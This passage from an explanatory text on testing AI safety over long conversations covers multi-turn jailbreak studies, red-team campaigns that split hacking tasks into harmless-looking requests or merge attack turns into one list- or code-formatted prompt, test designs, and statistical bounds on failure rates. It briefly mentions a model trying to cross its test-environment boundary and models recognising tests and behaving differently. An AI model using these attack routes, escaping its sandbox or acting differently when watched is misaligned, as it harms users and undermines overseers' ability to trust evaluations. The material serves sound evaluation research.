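A longer conversation also gives the model more evidence about what the user wants. Anthropic describes a test in which a user asked Opus 5 to research how abusers groom children. The model assumed good intentions and gave detailed information framed as prevention, then refused in later turns as the bad intent became apparent, so the early replies were the risky ones. Reviewers of the September model found that it sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Only the second failure fits the view that history weakens safeguards.

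Some attackers therefore try to hide the history from the model. For Anthropic's September tests, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking tasks. In ten sessions, its testers obtained material by splitting a task into individually acceptable requests that did not reveal the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model.

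In one of those four, the testers spread some of the work over new conversations. Neither a single-turn test nor an ordinary multi-turn test covers this case, because each conversation looks harmless by itself. To detect it, an evaluator would have to examine all of a user's conversations together.

### Merging a conversation into one message

If multi-turn attacks work because of what the user's messages contain, the same messages should also work when sent all at once. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which professional testers had broken through a model's defences. They put the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code, and left out the model's replies. The table's second and third columns show how often the response was harmful, and the last two show how often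 it received the maximum harmfulness score.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: merged, three formats | Maximum score: original | Maximum score: merged, three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 39.3% | 33.0–44.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 31.7% | 15.6–22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 16.0% | 10.1–11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 13.6% | 12.1–13.8% |

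The paper's main result is that merged prompts raised the rate of harmful responses by up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations. That figure uses the most harmful of the three merged responses for each conversation, so it compares three attempts with one, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that it is a best case. When each format was compared separately, merging raised the rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six.

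That is still strong evidence that much of the content works without a conversation, at least on these models from 2023 and 2024. But the merged prompts usually produced less harmful responses. The share of responses with the maximum score fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, and for GPT-4o mini it fell by between a quarter and a half. The model may have given less detail on each question because it had to answer them all in one response. Or its earlier replies in the conversation may have helped it produce the most harmful ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because merging the prompts both forces a single response and removes the earlier replies.

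The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because people had written each message in response to the system they were attacking, and GPT-4o would have replied differently. Some tactics also need a real exchange. Telling the model to continue from its refusal makes little sense in a merged prompt, where it has not refused anything. Merging made this tactic less effective, but it made irrelevant, distracting instructions more effective.

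Multi-turn testing can uncover weaknesses that a single message is then enough to exploit. Even if a prompt that merges the turns of a conversation works as well as the conversation itself, the testers first had to find its content over several turns, reading the replies as they went. A set of ordinary harmful questions would not have contained those prompts.

### Equal attempts, with and without the history

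An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the attacker the same number of messages in each version and changing only what is in the tested model's context. It could use one attacker model, one tested model, a set of harmful aims and a limit of ten messages for each aim.

In the first version, the messages form an ordinary conversation, so the tested model's context contains everything that came before. In the second, a program clears that context after every reply. The attacker can still learn from all the earlier replies, but each new message has to make sense by itself. A judge who doesn't know which version was used reads all ten replies together and decides whether the attacker has obtained the harmful content. The judge needs all ten because an attacker can combine fragments from different replies in either version.

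Suppose the attacker succeeds on 40 percent of the aims when the context is cleared. If it succeeds on 42 percent in ordinary conversations, extra attempts and the attacker's learning explain nearly all of that success. If it succeeds on 70 percent, the other 30 points depend on the context the model could see.

Either weaker refusals or mild follow-up messages that make sense only with the history could explain that difference, and Salmani and Lewis's results left both possibilities open. A third version addresses this by taking the ordinary conversations and putting everything before the last reply into one user message, as a quoted transcript. The content and the final request stay the same, but the earlier replies no longer appear as the model's own. If the last reply is harmful just as often, the content was enough to produce the harmful replies. A lower rate would mean that it matters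 whether the model appears to have complied already.

Each published comparison leaves out part of what is needed to measure the effect of history. Zhang and colleagues equalise the budget but have no version without history. Ha and colleagues remove the history but also remove the model's replies. The role-play experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of history because it kept the final request the same. It found that a late refusal in the history made compliance less likely, so history has some effect, at least in that setting. The size of the effect in current frontier models, once attempts are equal, is still unknown.

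If the number of attempts matters most, a developer can limit retries and watch for accounts that keep rephrasing a refused request. If conversation history matters most, those measures will do little for a person in distress who keeps talking but never retries a request, and the developer has to train and test the model on long conversations. The dispute hardly arises for rules like the 500-euro limit, because they can't be tested without the history, however many attempts are made.

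### Who writes the user's side?

Every multi-turn test needs something to supply the user's messages, and the choice affects what the results mean.

| Design | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Low once the model's replies depart from those the script expects | Low | High: every model receives the same messages |
| Simulated user | Moderate: the user responds, but may not behave like a person | Moderate: a second model plus expert-written instructions | Moderate: instructions stay the same, conversations vary |
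| Real conversation continued by the new model | High for the user's messages, lower for the history, which another model helped write | High: consent, privacy and anonymisation | High if the excerpts stay fixed |
| Adaptive auditor | Varies: good at finding rare failures, but often by unusual routes | High: many calls per finding | Low: each audit takes its own course |

A tester can run thousands of fixed scripts on every new model, but a script may stop making sense if the model answers an earlier turn differently than the script assumes. Suppose the script's second message is "Great, now expand on step three", but the model refused the first request. The model will probably ask what the user means, since there is no step three, and the conversation counts as safe. The script has tested only the first turn, whereas a real attacker would have rephrased the request. Song and colleagues report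 that their scripts stay coherent from turn to turn, but this doesn't guarantee that the scripts will fit a future model's replies.

Some tests fix the assistant's earlier replies as well, which can produce the opposite error. Imagine two models. Model A refuses a harmful opening request in 95 percent of conversations and model B in 50 percent. After refusing, both handle the final request safely 99 percent of the time. After complying, A does so 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent. In their own conversations, the overall rates of safe final replies are

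- A: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 96 percent
- B: 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 80 percent

A script in which the assistant has already complied gives A a score of 40 percent and B 60 percent, which ranks them in the wrong order. The script correctly measures how well each model recovers from a bad history, but A rarely creates such a history. Replaying real conversations, as Moore, Mock and colleagues did with the logs of people who reported harm, has the same limitation. This matters less when a company replaces the model behind an existing chat, because the new model does continue from the old one's replies.

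A simulated user avoids this by responding to what the tested model wrote. The results then depend on the simulator, so a tester who changes both the simulator and the model can't tell which one affected the score. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user in both July and September, which helps with comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5's overall single-turn score in the app still rose from 98.51 percent in the July card to 99.54 percent in the September card, and Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the tests. A developer comparing a new model with an old one should therefore run both on the current version of the tests, as Anthropic does.

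Adaptive auditors search for conversations in which the tested model fails. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model to invent a scenario and question the tested model, and another to score the transcript. In a related test of hacking safeguards, Anthropic allows an attacker model up to 400 calls and lets it rewind to an earlier point when an approach fails. A chat app user cannot normally erase a refusal from the model's context and try again 400 times, but a developer with direct access can do nearly the same.

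Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often users will meet it. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary of its test environment in 1.5 percent of cases. An investigator model had tailored those scenarios to elicit this behavior, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also be higher in some situation that the investigator did not test. Search results are easier to compare if they include the success rate for different numbers of attempts. For one benchmark of instructions hidden in emails and web pages, Anthropic gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The chance within 15 attempts fell from 83.2 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 percent with Haiku 5.5.

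A tester can use the designs together. For the assistant with three rules, an auditor might discover that it exceeds the spending limit after the user praises it for acting quickly. The tester could then instruct a simulated user to behave that way and run many conversations from the first turn to estimate how often the failure occurs. Saving the state just before one of the failures provides a fixed test that takes little compute to run on later versions. A new model that passes this test has handled one known situation correctly, but it may reach the limit through a different conversation, so the tester also has to rerun the simulated conversations from the first turn.

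## How many test conversations a safety claim needs

Suppose a tester runs 300 conversations with the assistant and it never exceeds the spending limit. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If each conversation independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing no violations in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time, so 1 percent is the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

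### What a clean record proves

For any number n of clean conversations, the upper bound is

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/n)

where δ is the accepted risk of passing a system that is worse than the bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning, uses this formula to show that about 45 clean runs give a bound of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer as the formula. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, relies on this "rule of three" to plan a few hundred runs for a claim that an agent does damage less than 1 percent of the time.

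| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Conversations needed, no failures | Conversations needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

In a product that handles a million similar conversations, a failure rate of 1 percent means 10,000 failures and a rate of 0.01 percent means 100. The last row may therefore be the relevant one, but testing every rule with 30,000 long conversations would be very expensive.

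Showing that a new version is safer than the old one can take more data than ruling out a high harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean record on the set is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent. But a clean record is 77 percent as likely at a rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent, so it gives almost no evidence about whether a developer has halved the rate of a rare failure.

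The table applies only if the tester fixes the number of conversations in advance. Suppose a tester plans to run 299 conversations and pass the assistant if none fails, but after one failure extends the test to 473 and passes the assistant if there is no second failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 percent would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Adding conversations in stages can save effort, but the tester has to correct for the extra chances to pass.

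The conversations also have to be independent. If a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone decides whether the assistant fails, the 300 conversations contain only ten separate observations, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Kaur raises the related problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently throughout. Every run then shares the same cause, so more runs add little. If an LLM judge misses half of all violations, the bound from 300 apparently clean conversations rises to 2 percent.

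### From single turns to whole conversations

With no failures in 1,000 single turns, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent per turn. If the turns of a conversation were independent and each failed at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 turns would be

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percent

Under this assumption, 1,000 clean turns provide as much evidence as ten clean conversations of 100 turns. Lowering the bound to 1 percent per conversation would require nearly 30,000 clean turns.

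Turns are not independent, however, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that performance on six kinds of task fell by an average of 39 percent when users gave their instructions over several turns instead of all at once. Most of the loss came from models becoming less reliable rather than less able. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's answers as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each answer depends on the one before. Simulations using this chain matched the accuracy of two models at turn 10 to within 4 percent.

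Dependence between turns would not by itself seriously undermine the calculation. If the failure rate were at most 0.3 percent at every turn, the chance of at least one failure in 100 turns could be no higher than 30 percent, the sum of the rates, however the turns were related. It could be as low as 0.3 percent if all the failures fell in the same few conversations. The more serious problem is that a single-turn test measures the failure rate only when the history is empty. Suppose the chance of a first failure is 0.3 percent at each of the first 50 turns and 2 percent at each of the next 50. About 69 percent of conversations would then contain a failure.

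A tester can avoid both problems by running complete conversations and counting each as one pass or one failure. The turns within a conversation may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the conversations are independent. The resulting bound applies only to conversations up to the length tested.

### The hazard at each turn

A pass or failure for the whole conversation leaves out when the failure happened. Survival analysis is a branch of statistics for the time until an event, such as a death or the breakdown of a machine. Let T be the turn on which the first failure occurs. The hazard is the chance of a first failure at turn t, given none before:

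h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance that a conversation is still free of failures after turn t is the product

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Two assistants can have the same average hazard but very different hazard curves. Suppose one has a hazard of 0.5 percent at each of 100 turns, while the other has none for the first 90 turns and 5 percent at each of the last ten. Both average 0.5 percent, and about 60 percent of conversations with either assistant get through all 100 turns without a failure. But a 50-turn test would find failures in 22 percent of conversations with the first assistant and none with the second. The late failures would also be hard to see in data from real use, where most conversations are short. If only one turn in a hundred came from after turn 90, the second assistant's average failure rate would be 0.05 percent.

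Conversations that stop early need care, since nobody knows whether they would have failed later. Statisticians call them censored. Suppose 100 conversations begin and ten fail within ten turns. Forty users then leave, and 12 of the remaining 50 conversations fail by turn 20. Counting the 40 as safe gives a safe share of 78 percent at turn 20, while leaving them out gives 38 of 60, or 63 percent. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each conversation for as long as it lasted:

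(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 12/50) = 0.90 × 0.76 ≈ 68 percent

The estimate is the product of one factor for each turn, 1 − d/n, where n is the number of conversations still running without a failure and d is the number that fail on that turn. It assumes that users who leave would have faced the same future risk as those who stay. If people leave because the assistant has started to behave oddly, the estimate is too optimistic. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a training method for models that handle text and images, avoids this bias by ending every test dialogue at ten turns.

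The tester should also report how many conversations reach each turn. If 300 conversations begin but only 30 reach turn 100, seeing no failures at that turn gives an upper bound of 9.5 percent on its hazard, rather than the 1 percent it would give if all 300 had reached it.

In practice, hazards vary over time. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran eight models 84,540 times on a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The agent took the small reward in about 17 percent of runs, and in many of those it did so on the first step. The hazard was flat for some models and spiked early for others, in some cases with a second peak late in the run. Taking the small reward broke no safety rule, so these results show that timing differs between models but not when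 an assistant becomes unsafe.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied nine models that answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages pressing them to change the answer. Abrupt changes from one message to the next raised the hazard, which is the risk that a model gives up its correct answer at a given turn if it hasn't already. A larger total change up to that point appeared to lower this risk, which the researchers interpret as adaptation. Part of that result may come from how the total is measured, since it grows with every turn in which the model keeps its answer.

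For very safe models, failures may be too rare to estimate a hazard. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, derive a lower limit on how many times a model can answer the same prompt before an unsafe reply appears. Because the guarantee is for repeated answers to one prompt, it doesn't apply to the turns of a conversation.

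### Certifying conversations drawn from a known distribution

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the method of counting whole conversations to chemical, biological and cybercrime risks. For each of 68 harmful aims, they collected 100 related but milder questions and linked those with similar meanings. A program then produces conversations by choosing questions at random or by moving at random along the links. This defines a probability distribution D over conversations, and the quantity to bound is

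p = P(a conversation drawn from D yields a catastrophic reply)

From the number of failures in a sample, the standard Clopper–Pearson method computes limits L and U such that

P(L ≤ p ≤ U) ≥ 0.95

The researchers drew 50 conversations for each aim and each of four distributions, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Under the most harmful distribution, the median interval was 72.1 to 93.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime and 0.1 to 10.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological risks. The lowest interval was 0 to 7.1 percent, for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime.

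Even if all 50 conversations are clean, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1 percent. (The formula uses 0.025 because the method splits the 5 percent error between the two limits.) The study can therefore show that a model is dangerous but is far too small to show that one is safe. An upper limit of 1 percent would take 368 clean conversations for each aim and distribution. The 95 percent confidence level applies to each interval separately, so up to about 14 of the 272 intervals per model could be expected to miss the true rate.

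The sampling assumption holds in these tests because a program draws the conversations from D. It doesn't hold for real users, who do not choose from 100 prepared questions, or for an attacker who searches instead of sampling. If 2 percent of the conversations in D succeed, an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it. In one of the four distributions, later questions depend on refusals, but they still come from the same set.

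The method isn't limited to such sets. Wang and colleagues note that another language model could modify the questions in response to the conversation, as long as the procedure defines a distribution. By the same reasoning, 300 clean conversations with a fixed simulated user certify an assistant for that simulated user, but not for people who behave differently.

### Multiplying worst cases

A guarantee for every possible user would have to hold in the worst conversation, not just in a random one. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to build such a guarantee from single turns. Let p be the lowest chance that the next turn is safe, over all safe states of a conversation and all user messages the attacker may send. If ρₖ is the chance that k turns all stay safe against the worst attacker,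 then

ρₖ ≥ pᵏ

If an agent acts safely on each turn with probability at least p, whatever happened earlier in the conversation, then it stays safe for n turns with probability at least pⁿ. The turns don't need to be independent, because p holds for even the worst history. But the bound falls quickly as n grows. With p = 0.95, it guarantees only an 8 percent chance of staying safe for 50 turns.

To improve on this, the researchers group similar conversation states into "modes". Suppose a turn within a mode is safe and stays in that mode with probability at least q, a turn that changes modes is safe with probability at least γ, and a conversation changes modes at most τ times. If the modes don't overlap,

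ρₖ ≥ q^(k − τ) × γ^τ

In the paper's example, with q = 0.98, γ = 0.7 and three changes in 20 turns, this gives 24 percent, compared with 12 percent from the simpler bound with p = 0.9. The comparison is inconsistent because p covers turns that change modes, so it can't be higher than 0.7. The gain also depends on the limit of three changes. An attacker who changes modes on every turn reduces the guarantee to 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1 percent.

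The paper's other proposed improvement does not work as described. It replaces p with β, the worst-case chance that the next turn is safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. Adding a condition can't make an event more likely, so β can't exceed p, and βᵏ is never better than pᵏ. In the Llama 2 experiments, β is given as 0.79 and p as 0.78, which is possible only because both are estimates from samples.

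| Model | Turns | Lower bound on staying safe | Stayed safe in scripted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |

Observed safety was always above the bound, which the researchers count as confirmation, but bounds this low are easy to satisfy. Each observed figure comes from 100 trials, so its margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, not the 5 that the paper gives. The bounds depend on about 100 samples per mode, which can show how safe typical states are but can't identify the worst one.

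The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change at most five characters of a reference message. It doesn't cover ordinary users, who rephrase whole sentences, or adaptive attackers, who invent new approaches. The scripted attacks escalate over several turns but don't change in response to the model's replies, so they don't test the guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

### Clean sheets and saved progress

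Some harms require an agent to complete several steps, and testers can examine each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests establish about a dangerous task with k milestones, such as an agent setting up its own servers. Testers prepare a starting state for each milestone and run the agent from there. A "clean sheet" means that no run passes its milestone. The risk to bound is V, the chance that a deployed agent completes all k milestones within B attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

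The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If checkpoints divide the task into a segments, and a failure sends the agent back to the start of its current segment, then

V ≤ C(B − k + a, a) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i on one attempt and C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from m. With no checkpoints, a is 1 and the first factor is B − k + 1. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, a equals k and the factor is C(B, k), which grows much faster.

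For example, suppose an agent has 30 attempts and a 10 percent chance on each of reaching the next of three milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the risk that it reaches all three is at most 28 × 0.001, or 2.8 percent. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs three successes anywhere in the 30 attempts, and the risk is 59 percent. A false account number in persistent memory resembles the second case, because it can remain stored after a session in which the agent fails to retrieve it.

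The researchers apply the bound to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, the largest common success rate compatible with 40 failures is 8.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. If every failure resets the task, the total risk stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the risk stays below 1 percent for only 10 attempts.

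Starting from prepared states saves the tester a lot of work. Establishing a success rate of 0.00006 this way takes 40 short clean runs, compared with about 61,000 clean runs of the complete task. The tester needs more runs if the agent can save its progress. To show that the risk stays below 0.01 percent over a million attempts at four milestones, a tester needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures reset the task and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

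These savings depend on two strong assumptions. The agent must be unable to skip a milestone or take another route, and after every possible history, its chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than the rate in the tests. Suppose that in 10 percent of campaigns an attacker has a trick that makes every step succeed, and that every step fails in the rest. If two milestones are tested separately, the agent will pass each in about 10 percent of tests. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of 1 percent, but the real risk is 10 percent.

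The bound allows an attacker to adapt but assumes that nothing the attacker learns raises the chance of success above the tested rate. Real attackers learn from their failures in order to raise that chance. In ordinary conversations, too, an earlier concession may make the next one more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't check this assumption, and that prepared states may differ from those an agent reaches by itself.

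### Measuring how good the attacker is

When attackers search for weaknesses, the number of clean attempts matters less than how likely the search was to find a weakness that exists. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities: q₁, the chance that an attack campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

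(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign divides those odds by nine. In Kaur's calculation, about 4,400 clean prompts provide the same amount of evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1 percent from 0.05 percent. If both probabilities are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence. These values are illustrative, not measured from real attacks.

A developer could estimate q₁ by planting known faults. For the spending limit, the developer might build 20 versions of the assistant that lose the limit under different conditions, such as after the third compaction or when the user switches language. If the attacker finds the fault in 18 of them, a failed campaign against the real assistant is substantial evidence that it has no fault of a similar kind. A failed campaign is weak evidence if the attacker finds only two of the planted faults, even if the campaign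 included many conversations.
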